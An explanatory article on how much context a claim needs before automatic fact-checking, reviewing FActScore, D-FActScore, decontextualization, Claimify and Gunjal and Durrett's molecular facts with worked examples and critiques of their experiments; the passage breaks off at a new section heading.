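# Molecular facts: how much context a claim needs before it can be fact-checked

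## What goes wrong when a fact-checker splits a text into very small claims?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that mixes true and false statements. To find the false ones automatically, researchers usually split the text into very small claims and look for evidence on each. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that these claims are often too small to judge correctly, because splitting removes the words that identify who or what a claim is about. They propose restoring just enough context to make each claim unambiguous, and they call the result a molecular fact. Gunjal and Durrett, then both at the University of Texas at Austin, published the paper in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

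### From a paragraph to a score

Judging a whole paragraph as true or false is rarely useful. A machine-written biography contains dozens of pieces of information, and strictly speaking, one wrong date makes the whole biography false. Single sentences have the same problem. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Some earlier evaluators had added a "partial support" verdict, but it is vague, so annotators may well disagree about when it applies. Others required support for every piece, so a biography with one error scored zero, the same as one that was almost entirely invented.

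Min and colleagues split the text more finely, into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model breaks each sentence of the text into atomic facts. A verifier, either a person or another model, then checks each fact separately against a body of evidence such as Wikipedia and labels it supported or not supported. Researchers now call this procedure decompose-then-verify. "Supported" means only that the chosen source backs the fact. When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 facts about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, they found backing for three.

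The score itself is a simple fraction:

FActScore of a text = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts

A model's FActScore is the average of that fraction over the prompts it didn't refuse. Every fact has the same weight, and a text doesn't score higher for covering more information.

In one sentence from the 2023 data, a model wrote that Ylona Garcia had been in various TV shows, including *Maalaala Mo Kaya*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *ASAP* (All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party). This sentence became eight atomic facts. Wikipedia supported four of them: that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, what *ASAP* stands for, and that it is a TV show. Wikipedia did not support the two facts that she appeared in the other programmes. The remaining two facts were that each of those programmes is a TV show. The human annotators marked both "irrelevant",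 an extra label for facts that no longer matter because the fact they depend on is unsupported. Irrelevant facts still count in the denominator, so the sentence scores 4/8, or 50%.

Annotators used this method to check biographies of 183 people, and gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the procedure has lasted better, partly because it can run without people. Human checking cost about $4 a biography, while the best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores.

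Small claims also help with error localization, which means identifying which part of a text is wrong. Min and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT correct its own sentences using Wikipedia passages. They scored how well it picked out the words that a human editor had changed. It scored 43.9 without verdicts on the atomic facts and 63.5 with them. A fact-checker that goes back to larger claims loses some of this benefit.

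### How small is atomic?

The term "atomic fact" suggests a smallest possible unit, but Gunjal and Durrett point out that researchers who use it rarely define that unit rigorously. For example, a splitter could keep "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" whole or split it into three facts, about the medal, the venue and the date. They also cite a comparison by Miriam Wanner and colleagues, from *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 with one splitting method to 32.9 with another. Human experts who revised machine-made facts for Min and colleagues also changed how finely the text was divided, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

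The number of facts matters because it is the denominator of the score. If a coarser splitter had kept only Garcia's three named appearances and skipped the filler about which titles are TV shows, one fact in three would have had support. The sentence would have scored 33% instead of 50%, even though its wording and the evidence were the same.

### Losing track of who a claim is about

Finer splitting also leaves less context in each piece. If the medallist sentence is reduced to "She was a medallist", it is true of thousands of women. Such claims are a normal result of the method. The worked examples that Min and colleagues gave their splitting model include "He is successful" and "He was a composer", and a verifier that sees only those words can't tell whom to look up.

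Replacing the pronoun with a name often fixes the problem, but not when several people share the name. Two Swedish sportswomen, for instance, are named Ann Jansson. One played football for Hammarby IF and for Sweden. The other was a race walker who took silver in the 10 km walk at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. In Gunjal and Durrett's example, the claim "Ann Jansson was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" comes from a paragraph about the footballer, who won no such medal, so it is false. Without that paragraph, the sentence can be read as a true claim about the walker, and a verifier that finds the walker's page will mark it supported.

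If a claim doesn't make clear what a pronoun refers to, the verifier may be unable to check it, but someone might notice the problem. A shared name is worse, because the verifier finds real evidence, in a reliable source, for a claim that the original text never made.

### A biography of two men that scores 100%

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that language models produce such cases readily. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. It wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970, which merges two men of that name, an Olympic swimmer (1936–2022) and an American football coach (1894–1970). The man it described never existed, but a Wikipedia page supports each atomic fact in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%.

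To test this at scale, Chiang and Lee built a dataset called AmbigBio. They drew 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people or things that share a name. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved the five best-matching Wikipedia passages and told a model to write a biography from those passages alone. They left in the page titles, including tags such as "(Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell people apart, but many still merged them. One paragraph on John Hemming attributes a second man's grammar school and a third man's physics degree to an explorer born in Vancouver, yet it also has a FActScore of 100%.

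Their remedy, D-FActScore (the D stands for "disambiguated"), changes the checking and leaves the atomic facts alone. It works in three steps:

1. Put two facts in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person.
2. Match each group to one real person, the one whose Wikipedia page fits its facts best.
3. Check every fact in the group against that person's page and no other.

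Both scores divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts. A paragraph about Dick Hanley might contain ten facts, six true of the swimmer and four of the coach. FActScore gives it 10/10. D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group, finds that the swimmer's page is the best match, and gives it 6/10. If the paragraph had made clear that it described two men, there would be two groups and D-FActScore would also give it 10/10. In a real example from Chiang and Lee, a paragraph that properly separates two men named Joseph F. Smith gets 87% on both measures.

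They then hired three annotators to score 300 paragraphs by hand, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns of the table show how many people a reader would think a paragraph described and how many it really drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People drawn on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
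| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Some drop from FActScore to D-FActScore was almost inevitable, because a fact that one particular page supports also counts as supported when any page will do. The size of the drop and the change in ranking are more informative. Llama scores higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama often copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which keeps each fact accurate but doesn't distinguish between the people.

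The exact figures are uncertain. A single annotator labelled 90% of the paragraphs, and when two annotators labelled the same Llama paragraph, they agreed on 74.4% of the verdicts. An automatic version of the measure ranked the three models in the same order but put Llama's drop at about nine points rather than sixteen. The names were also chosen for being ambiguous, and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how often an ordinary biography merges two people.

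### How much of this is FActScore's fault?

Splitting a text into very small claims does less harm than the Dick Hanley case suggests. The 100% score follows from FActScore's definition, which counts a claim as supported if anything in the knowledge source supports it. Chiang and Lee's annotators followed that definition exactly, accepting a fact if any Wikipedia page supported it and ignoring the paragraph the fact came from.

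The automatic scorer that Min and colleagues built is stricter. It retrieves passages only from the page of the person the biography is supposed to be about, and the prompt to the verifier, reproduced in an appendix to *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), opens by naming that person. "She was a medallist" then has an obvious subject, and nothing on the footballer's page supports a medal in walking. The original project's human annotators had a safeguard too, because their instructions told them to read each fact in the light of its original sentence. When a model that had been asked about John Estes described an actor named William Estes, they marked all four resulting facts irrelevant.

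Min and colleagues' own error analysis also found mistakes caused by missing context. They examined 30 wrong verdicts from the automatic verifier that judged individual facts best, and traced 7% to facts that depended on missing context and 70% to retrieved passages that contained no direct evidence.

Pronouns can still cause errors even when the topic is named, though. Wanner and colleagues ran FActScore with a small LLaMA model as the verifier, and it rejected "She has appeared in several television series", a claim about the actress Susan Sarandon. It accepted the same claim when her name replaced "She". So lost context can lead a verifier to reject true claims as well as accept false ones.

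The criticism therefore applies most strongly when nobody has picked out the right page in advance. This is normal for a fact-checker that searches the open web or checks a text about several people.

### Putting the context back

D-FActScore handles the problem by narrowing the evidence, which requires a source already sorted by person, such as Wikipedia. The web mostly isn't sorted this way, and Chiang and Lee concede that it may be hard to work out which web pages are about the same person. The alternative is to rewrite the claim so that it keeps its meaning out of context.

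That idea predates the current fact-checkers. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, set out to rewrite sentences so that they can stand alone. They take a sentence *s* and its context *c*, the sentences before it, and call a new sentence *s′* a valid decontextualization of *s* if it meets two conditions:

1. A reader can interpret *s′* with no context at all.
2. The truth-conditional meaning of *s′* with no context is the same as that of *s* in context *c*.

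Truth-conditional meaning is, roughly, what would have to be the case for the sentence to be true. Choi and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence that begins "Their best result thus far". Their rewrite names the team and the tournament, so the sentence is about the Croatia national football team's best result thus far in the FIFA World Cup, which was reaching the 2018 final. The rewrite need not preserve what the original only suggests, such as that Croatia has never won. "Thus far" stays because Choi and colleagues assume that the rewrite has the same time and place of writing as the original.

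Most sentences need edits before they make sense alone. In the study's Wikipedia sample, only about 30% needed none, and more than 60% needed fairly simple ones. Annotators judged roughly a tenth impossible to repair, often because the sentence belonged to a longer story. In a pilot study, news and literary text proved substantially harder than Wikipedia.

Choi and colleagues' definition often allows several rewrites of the same sentence. Given a sentence about where "the competition" took place, one annotator wrote "American Baking Competition" and another added that this was a reality television series. Both are valid. For Ann Jansson, the name alone isn't enough because it fits two women, and adding "Swedish" doesn't help because both are Swedish. Adding "the footballer", her date of birth, her club, or all of these would identify her and meet the definition.

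## What is a molecular fact, and how is one produced?

A claim can have several valid rewrites, and those with more detail are harder to verify because a fact-checker has to confirm everything in the claim. Each added detail must appear in the evidence and could be wrong. Gunjal and Durrett therefore keep Choi and colleagues' definition and add a rule for choosing among the rewrites that meet it.

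### Two criteria

They start with a prompt x, the response r that a language model gave, and a claim c taken from that response. (In Choi and colleagues' definition, c stood for the context.) They assume that the claim has one full meaning when someone reads it with the prompt and the response, and they write that meaning as I(c | x, r). Their first criterion, decontextuality, requires a rewrite m to keep this meaning without any help from the context:

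meaning of m, read alone = I(c | x, r)

This is formally the same as Choi and colleagues' requirement, but meeting it for fact-checking often requires adding more information. Like "Ann Jansson", the name "George Town" needs a description, because there is a George Town in the Cayman Islands and another in Malaysia. The missing context can also be an event, or a qualification such as "in the field of biochemistry".

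The second criterion, minimality, picks one of the rewrites that pass. Let M be the set of those rewrites, E(m) the set of documents that fully support the rewrite m, and |E(m)| the number of documents in that set. Then:

best rewrite = the m in M with the largest |E(m)|

A source fully supports a rewritten claim only if it supports every detail in it. A newspaper report may describe the right woman and the right event, but it doesn't fully support a rewrite that also gives her birth date unless the report includes that date.

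A worked example needs a true claim, so this one uses "She represented Sweden" instead of the false claim that the footballer Ann Jansson won an athletics medal. The new claim is true of both the footballer and the race walker of the same name. Suppose that 40 documents report it of the footballer and 30 of the walker. These counts and those below are invented.

| Rewrite | Clear who it is about? | Documents that fully support it (invented) |
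|---|---|---|
| Ann Jansson represented Sweden | No | 70 |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, represented Sweden | Yes | 38 |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 and formerly of Hammarby IF, represented Sweden | Yes | 4 |

The bare name has the most support, but 30 of its 70 documents are about the wrong woman, so it fails decontextuality and is ruled out. "The Swedish footballer" has 38 supporting documents, compared with 4 for the longest version. It leaves out only the two documents that never mention her sport, while the longest version leaves out every document that doesn't give both her birth date and her club.

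Gunjal and Durrett apply the same reasoning to a man named Jason Martin. A rewrite could call him a "rugby player" or a former player for the North Queensland Cowboys, and they consider either description specific enough. They prefer "rugby player" because it is more lasting and widely known, so more documents are likely to support it.

A molecular fact is a rewrite that meets both criteria.

### Two prompts

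Gunjal and Durrett produce molecular facts by prompting GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, twice for each claim. Both prompts contain worked examples.

In stage 1, the model looks for ambiguity. It names the claim's main subject, uses its stored knowledge to list the people or things that share the name, and chooses a type of detail that would tell them apart. For Osgood, the example answer lists two men, an American radio and television commentator and the American psychologist Charles E. Osgood, and chooses "profession" as the type. Another example, about the film producer David Heyman, chooses occupation over nationality because it treats Heyman and his namesake as both British.

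In stage 2, the model receives the old claim, the subject's name, the chosen type of detail and the full response, and writes the new claim. In the example, the old claim is "He is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning", and the response describes Osgood as a "renowned American radio and television commentator and writer". The new claim is "Charles Osgood, the commentator, is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning." It takes only "commentator" from the description, because that word is enough to identify him and fits a claim about hosting a programme.

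When a name is unambiguous, stage 2 adds no description. In the stage 1 example for the claim that Ruth Bader Ginsburg served as a Supreme Court justice, the model identifies nobody else with a similar name and returns "None". If the claim had begun with "She", the model would still replace the pronoun with Ginsburg's name.

The stage 2 examples drop the list of namesakes and keep only the subject's name and the type of detail. So the model uses its stored knowledge to determine whether a claim needs a description and what kind, but it is supposed to take the description itself from the response.

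The two Osgood examples aren't quite consistent, though. The stage 1 template has a slot for the claim but none for the response, and the claim in its example already contains Osgood's name and job. If the claim were only "He is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning", the model would have to identify him from its training data, and "She was a medallist" wouldn't contain enough information to identify anyone. As printed, the method seems to need claims that already name their subject.

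### How closely does the method follow the definition?

The definition covers any context that a claim needs, but the two prompts deal only with the claim's subject. Gunjal and Durrett assume that usually just one entity in a claim is ambiguous, which they say is true of their data. In the invented example "Jason Martin moved to George Town", both names are ambiguous, and the method would describe Martin but leave the town unclear. Gunjal and Durrett acknowledge that they focus on ambiguous entities and that their main test of the method uses English-language biographies.

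The method also never counts documents, so its prompts only approximate the formula's definition of a good rewrite. Under the stage 2 prompt, the model must add the "most important distinguishing details" and as little information as possible, which means predicting which details the evidence is likely to contain. A person's profession is probably a good choice, because most articles about a person mention it. With three candidate rewrites and 100 documents, following the formula exactly would take 300 verifier checks for a single claim, and those checks would already give the fact-checker's verdict.

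False claims cause a deeper problem, which Gunjal and Durrett don't discuss. If the footballer never won an athletics medal, no accurate document supports the claim that she did, so every rewrite has a count of zero, however it identifies her. Under the formula, "the Swedish footballer" then ties with the version that adds her birth date and club. The same happens with a true claim that no available document reports. This is a serious gap in the formal definition, since the purpose of fact-checking is to find false claims.

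Their prose explanation is less precise but works better. They recommend details that "can typically be inferred from evidence", which makes sense whether or not the claim is true. One could make this precise by counting the documents that confirm the added description, whether or not they support the rest of the claim. Many documents would confirm that Ann Jansson is a Swedish footballer, and fewer would confirm her date of birth, so the count would favor the shorter version even for the false medal claim.

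The definition is also loose in a second way. Gunjal and Durrett describe a molecular fact as one that adds "as little information as possible", as if this were the same as having the most supporting documents. The two criteria agree when one rewrite contains everything in another plus something extra. Any document that fully supports the longer rewrite must also support the shorter one, so the shorter one has at least as many supporting documents.

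Two descriptions can still tie. If all 38 documents in the invented example also make her nationality clear, "the footballer" and "the Swedish footballer" have equal counts, and the only reason to drop "Swedish" is the advice to add as little as possible.

When two rewrites add different details, the one that adds less information may match fewer documents. "Born in 1957" is a short addition, but match reports rarely give a player's year of birth. "The footballer who played for Hammarby IF and Sweden" adds more information, yet a typical article about her career might contain all of it. Counting documents would favour the longer description, which is probably the better choice for a fact-checker, who has to work with the evidence that exists.

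### Does every claim have one clear meaning?

Both criteria depend on a claim having a single meaning in its context, but sometimes the original text is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that the molecular-facts method forces the model to resolve such ambiguities anyway. They also object that it relies on the model's stored knowledge instead of the sentence and its context, which risks adding errors. Both work at Microsoft, where they developed a competing method, Claimify.

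Stage 2 draws on the response as well as the model's stored knowledge, because the model receives the response and is instructed to use it when adding a description. In the Osgood example, the word "commentator" comes from the biography, not from stored knowledge.

But the prompt doesn't tell the model what to do when the response lacks the detail, and it gives the model no option to answer that it can't tell. Suppose a response about the footballer gives her name and birthplace but never mentions her sport, and stage 1 requires a profession. The model could add one from memory and write "Ann Jansson, the race walker". The false medal claim would then become a true claim about another woman, and a verifier would correctly mark it supported. Adding "footballer" would give the right verdict here, but the claim would still contain something the response never stated.

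*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a much stricter prompt to guard against this sort of silent change. The model must copy each claim exactly as written, even if the claim is implausible or contradicts itself, and use no outside knowledge, so that the claims checked are those in the original text and not corrected versions. But the model must also write standalone sentences, and it can't make "She was a medallist" stand alone without changing at least one word.

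Banning all outside knowledge also makes shared names harder to detect, because a shared name often looks unambiguous in context. A paragraph about the footballer gives no hint that a race walker has the same name. A fact-checker has to learn this from a model's memory or by looking it up, and memory is a weak source for obscure people. If the walker wasn't in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, stage 1 will return "None" and the verifier will get the name without any clarifying detail.

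Looking names up seems safer, and Gunjal and Durrett report some evidence for this in an appendix. They gave a model Wikipedia's information about people with similar names and tested it at the point where a biography switches from one person to a namesake. It did much better than the fully automatic methods. The model also saw the whole passage and rewrote all its claims together, so the lookup may not explain all of the improvement.

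### Leaving unclear sentences out

Metropolitansky and Larson's own solution, Claimify, skips sentences whose ambiguity it can't resolve. It takes a question and a machine-written answer, and examines the answer sentence by sentence. Before extracting any claims, it uses a language model to check whether the sentence has more than one possible reading, either because a phrase such as "the policy" or "next year" has an unclear reference or because the grammar allows two interpretations. If it does, the model assesses whether a group of readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on one reading. If they would not, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. In their experiments, they ran this step three times per sentence and kept the sentence if at least two runs found no unresolvable ambiguity.

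One example sentence mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi". The context doesn't show whether Taniguchi made the announcement or created the project, so a method that must always produce a claim would have to pick one reading.

Few sentences get this label. In a set of answers from Microsoft Copilot, Metropolitansky and Larson found that Mistral Large applied it to 5.4% of sentences, GPT-4o to 3.2% and DeepSeek-V3 to 2.4%. Declining therefore reduces coverage only slightly. But the highest rate is more than twice the lowest on the same answers, so the label depends a good deal on which model applies it. They leave it to future work to measure how accurately models detect ambiguity.

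When they removed this step and used GPT-4o, the share of claims that followed from the original text fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 98.3%. The score for how well the claims captured the checkable content and left out the rest fell further, from 83.7 to 75.9. They found no significant difference in whether missing context would change a claim's verdict. So the step seems to improve the claims overall, but these results don't show that it makes them less likely to lack important context.

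Claimify also discards a whole sentence even when only part of it is unclear, so any error in the clear part goes unnoticed. For example, it rejected a sentence about solar power partly because "10 years from now" had no date to count from. The same sentence said that solar power emits no greenhouse gas, which a fact-checker could have looked up.

Rejecting a sentence also doesn't deal with the problem that molecular facts were meant to solve. None of the six rejected sentences that Metropolitansky and Larson print involves two people with the same name. Readers of a paragraph about the footballer would all agree on who Ann Jansson is, so Claimify would probably accept the sentence and might well leave her name without a description. Claimify can also overlook missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which contains no ambiguous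 phrase but doesn't say when.

Another option is to leave an unclear claim as it is. *TriQua* (2026) does this in a prompt for judging whether extracted claims can stand alone. The model first reads only the claim and looks for words that point to something outside it, such as "other conferences". If the source text identifies those conferences, the claim fails for omitting them. If the source is equally vague, the claim passes. This avoids inventing a meaning or discarding the sentence, but the verifier has to judge a claim as vague as the original.

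## What did the paper's two experiments find?

Gunjal and Durrett tested their two criteria in separate experiments. One measured the harm when a rewrite adds too much context, and the other measured whether rewriting helps when several people share a name.

### Four versions of each claim

They compared these treatments:

- ATOMIC leaves the claim as the splitter produced it.
- SIMPLE-DECONTEXT uses a single prompt. The model sees the claim and the full response, fills in pronouns and incomplete names, and adds context about the subject.
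- SAFE-DECONTEXT uses the revision prompt from SAFE, a fact-checker that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024.
- MOLECULAR-DECONTEXT is the two-stage method that looks for namesakes first.

FActScore can leave "he" in a claim because it checks every claim against one chosen Wikipedia article, as Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) explain in *VERISCORE*. SAFE splits text with almost the same prompt but searches Google for evidence, so it first needs a revision step to replace vague references, with one model call per claim. Gunjal and Durrett used only this step from SAFE. They describe it as stricter than SIMPLE about adding new information.

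The SIMPLE prompt includes an instruction to make minimal changes, but some of its worked examples add more than they need to. In one, the claim "4AD had released three of her albums" is rewritten with Heidi Berry's name in place of "her", which would have been enough, but the rewrite also mentions that she later left to start the band Lost Girls. Some of SIMPLE's excess may therefore come from its examples, and a better-written single prompt might have performed better.

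### Experiment 1: can added context hide the error?

When a claim contains two pieces of information and the evidence backs only one, the verifier rejects the whole claim, and the reader can't tell which piece failed. To find out how often rewriting causes this, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from a set of ChatGPT answers that Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, had collected and labelled. (The original set has 678 claims in 94 answers. The higher number probably comes from splitting the answers again with FActScore's method.) The experiment doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, because a model writes the evidence to order. One of the paper's examples is about an album by the pop group Blackpink:

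1. Rewrite the claim. "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018."
2. Look for a second fact. An entailment model compares the rewrite with all the atomic facts from the same answer. This rewrite entails the original claim, but it also entails that "Blackpink in Your Area" is a compilation album.
3. Write an article that leaves out the second fact. GPT-4 Turbo writes a news story that contains the other facts in the answer and never mentions that the album is a compilation.
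4. Check the claim before and after rewriting. If the article supports the original claim but supports neither the rewrite nor the omitted fact, the added detail has flipped the verdict.

The verifier was AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. Gunjal and Durrett also tried GPT-4 in a preliminary analysis and got very similar results. They ran the experiment on SAFE and SIMPLE only:

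| Share of the 812 claims | SAFE | SIMPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite contains a second fact, and a usable article exists | 8.49% | 23.39% |
| Verdict flips from supported to not supported | 3.94% | 13.42% |
| Verdict flips, and the added detail was unnecessary | 1.7% | 9.6% |

The last row comes from a manual review by Gunjal and Durrett. They checked the flipped cases, 32 for SAFE and 109 for SIMPLE, and excluded those where the claim needed the extra detail or the entailment model had made a mistake. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US" before anyone can check it. They excluded more than half of SAFE's flips and just over a quarter of SIMPLE's.

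Some of these judgments are debatable. For example, "released in 2020" was accepted as a necessary addition to a claim about another Blackpink album, although the album's title would also have identified it. Even a necessary detail can make an error harder to locate. If a verifier rejects the claim about US taxes, the reader doesn't know whether the country or the date is wrong. Minimality can reduce this problem but can't remove it.

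The final rates look small, but they apply to every claim in a response. Gunjal and Durrett suggest thinking of a response with five sentences and three claims in each. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of the 15 claims has the problem is:

SAFE: 1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁵ ≈ 23%

SIMPLE: 1 − (1 − 0.096)¹⁵ ≈ 78%

They also argue that a biography with dozens of claims can easily contain "a handful" of such cases. This works for a loose prompt like SIMPLE but is weak for a careful one like SAFE. For 30 claims, the expected number of cases is about three with SIMPLE and only 0.5 with SAFE. The cases also probably aren't independent. A model that describes an album too fully in one claim is likely to do so in the next, which would concentrate the problem in fewer responses.

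More importantly, every article in the experiment was written to leave out the added detail. Real evidence will often include it, and then the verdict doesn't change. So the 23% and 78% are the chances that a response contains a vulnerable claim. The chance of a wrong verdict is lower, by an amount that depends on how often real sources leave details out. Song and colleagues provide a hint. Their annotators compared 320 machine-extracted claims with Google search results and found that the results contradicted only 2.8% of them. For another 40%, some part of the claim was neither supported nor contradicted. Missing details were thus far more common than conflicting ones, though the missing part may often have been the claim's main point rather than added context.

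This experiment shows that excess context can do harm, and that a strict prompt does much less harm than a loose one. Gunjal and Durrett didn't test the molecular method in it, so it provides no direct evidence that molecular facts avoid the problem.

### Experiment 2: people who share a name

The second experiment does include the molecular method. Chiang and Lee had collected biographies of people with shared names and had annotators label them. Gunjal and Durrett drew 726 claims at random from this set. For each claim, the verifier checked the Wikipedia pages of everyone with that name. A verdict of "supported" counted as correct only if the annotators agreed and the support came from the right person's page.

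| Method | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, not-supported claims | Average words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| MOLECULAR | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| SIMPLE | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

All three kinds of rewriting beat ATOMIC, and SIMPLE did best overall. The molecular method came first only on the claims that annotators had marked not supported. Those are the claims a fact-checker most needs to catch, so this could be a real advantage, but the numbers behind it are small. The paper doesn't give the number of not-supported claims, but the accuracies imply it. If p is their share of the sample, the ATOMIC row requires

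77.5 × (1 − p) + 22.4 × p = 68.7

which gives p ≈ 0.16, or about 116 claims. The other rows give the same answer. Of those 116, the molecular method got 45 right and SIMPLE got 39.

The molecular method's lead of six claims could easily be luck. Suppose the two methods disagreed on 20 of the 116 claims (the real number isn't reported), and the molecular method was right on 13 of them. Twenty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. The molecular method's lead of 19 claims over ATOMIC is much harder to attribute to chance. But the molecular method still accepted 71 of the 116 claims that it should have rejected.

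### Where the accuracy gain comes from

Gunjal and Durrett also break the errors down by type. Converted from percentages to claims, and with "true" and "false" standing for the annotators' supported and not supported, their figures are:

| Method | True claim, several people's pages support it | True claim, only the wrong person's page supports it | True claim, no page supports it | False claim, some page supports it |
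|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC | 118 | 6 | 13 | 90 |
| SAFE | 87 | 7 | 20 | 79 |
| MOLECULAR | 67 | 11 | 35 | 71 |
| SIMPLE | 57 | 11 | 28 | 77 |

Most of the improvement is in the first column. A bare claim such as "He was a composer" matches several people's pages, which apparently counts as an error even when the right page is among them. This rule is reasonable for a fact-checker that has to show its evidence, because a verdict based on a namesake's page is right only by chance.

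The first two columns don't count as errors for a fact-checker that only reports verdicts. Without them, ATOMIC scores 85.8%, SAFE 86.4%, SIMPLE 85.5% and MOLECULAR 85.4%. These scores differ by only a handful of claims. Accepting every claim would score 84%, the share of true claims in the sample. In this experiment, rewriting made it much clearer whose page supported a claim. It hardly changed how many verdicts were right, because it caught more false claims but wrongly rejected about as many more true ones.

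The third column counts these lost true claims, which no page supports. The molecular method has the most, with 35, compared with 28 for SIMPLE and 13 for ATOMIC. This matters for the paper's argument because minimality is supposed to keep claims easy to support. The breakdown doesn't show whether the method added details that the right page doesn't mention or sometimes added the wrong description, though either is possible.

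### A manual review of 25 claims

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a rewrite contains the right amount of context, so Gunjal and Durrett also reviewed a random sample of 25 claims by hand. They labelled a rewrite ambiguous if it could still refer to the wrong person, non-minimal if it contained more than it needed to stand alone, and minimal if it had neither fault.

| Method | Minimal | Non-minimal | Ambiguous |
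|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| MOLECULAR | 52% | 24% | 24% |

This is the best evidence for the molecular method. SAFE never added too much, but it left three quarters of the claims ambiguous. That fits its tendency to change claims little or not at all, as with the 27% of claims in the main sample that it left untouched. SIMPLE's rewrites were about as long as the molecular ones but much more often contained the wrong material, probably because its prompt doesn't include an instruction to look for namesakes.

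With only 25 claims, each claim counts for four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 34% to 70% for the molecular method, 11% to 43% for SAFE and 6% to 35% for SIMPLE. The lead over SIMPLE is probably real, and the lead over SAFE is less certain. These intervals account only for sampling error. Deciding how much context is enough also takes judgment, and Gunjal and Durrett don't report how often reviewers agreed. Metropolitansky and Larson later used a less direct test in their own evaluation. They have a model write the fullest version of a claim, answering any question a reader might have that the source text clearly answers, and then check whether the extra context would change the verdict.

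The review also suggests roughly how the molecular method might have done in the first experiment. A quarter of its rewrites contained unnecessary detail, more than SAFE's but fewer than SIMPLE's, so it would probably have hidden more errors than SAFE.

### When a biography slides from one person to another

The hardest claims occur at what Gunjal and Durrett call the entity switch point, where a biography about one person starts using facts about someone else with the same name. The merged biography of John Hemming describes an explorer and then attributes another man's physics degree to him. A reader would think the explorer earned the degree, so a good rewrite of the claim would say that John Hemming, the explorer, earned it, which no page would support.

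An appendix reports accuracy at and around these points, this time using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every method did much worse at the switch. SIMPLE and SAFE fell below ATOMIC, possibly because replacing "he" with the shared name makes the claim a better match for the namesake's page. The molecular method held up better and beat SAFE by 3.5%, but its accuracy also fell. It handles each claim separately, so it can describe the same man by his profession in one claim and by something else in the next.

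The rewrites made with Wikipedia's information about the namesakes did far better. Their prompt has the model pick one fact that identifies the first person described and attach it to every claim until the passage explicitly introduces someone else. If the passage switches to a namesake without saying so, the claims are still about the first person. Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore does something similar when it groups facts by the person a reader would take them to be about. The better results suggest that rewriting claims one at a time is part of the problem.

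### Do molecular facts strike a balance?

Gunjal and Durrett conclude that molecular facts "strike a balance" between minimality and accuracy. They point out that the three rewriting methods lie on a Pareto frontier, meaning that none is both longer and less accurate than another. But on length and overall accuracy alone, there is little reason to choose the molecular method. It uses five more words per claim than SAFE for an extra 1.3 points of accuracy, and SIMPLE gains another 1.5 points with about half a word more. The evidence for a balance comes mostly from the 25 claims reviewed by hand, with some support from the molecular method's six-claim lead on false claims.

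The test also suited the method, which looks for ambiguous names, because every name in the data was ambiguous. The method would help less in ordinary text, where most names cause no confusion. Gunjal and Durrett acknowledge that they used only English-language biographies and high-performing models, which in 2024 meant GPT-4 Turbo. They also didn't study errors from the splitting step, some of which rewriting might repair.

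The researchers wanted to run an end-to-end test, in which one system writes responses and another finds evidence and checks them, but they knew of no ready-made pipeline for it. In their second experiment, the dataset included the relevant Wikipedia pages, so the verifier never had to search. On the open web, the wording of a claim can also determine which documents a search returns. Adding "the Swedish footballer" might help find the page for the right Ann Jansson, but a long description might make it harder to find evidence for the fact that needs checking.

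## Is rewriting each claim the best way to give a fact-checker context?

A molecular fact includes its context in the claim, so the verifier has to confirm the context too. Some later researchers have tried to avoid this by keeping the claim short and showing the context separately, or by grading each piece of context on its own. Others ask whether the missing context would change the verdict.

### Showing the context beside the claim

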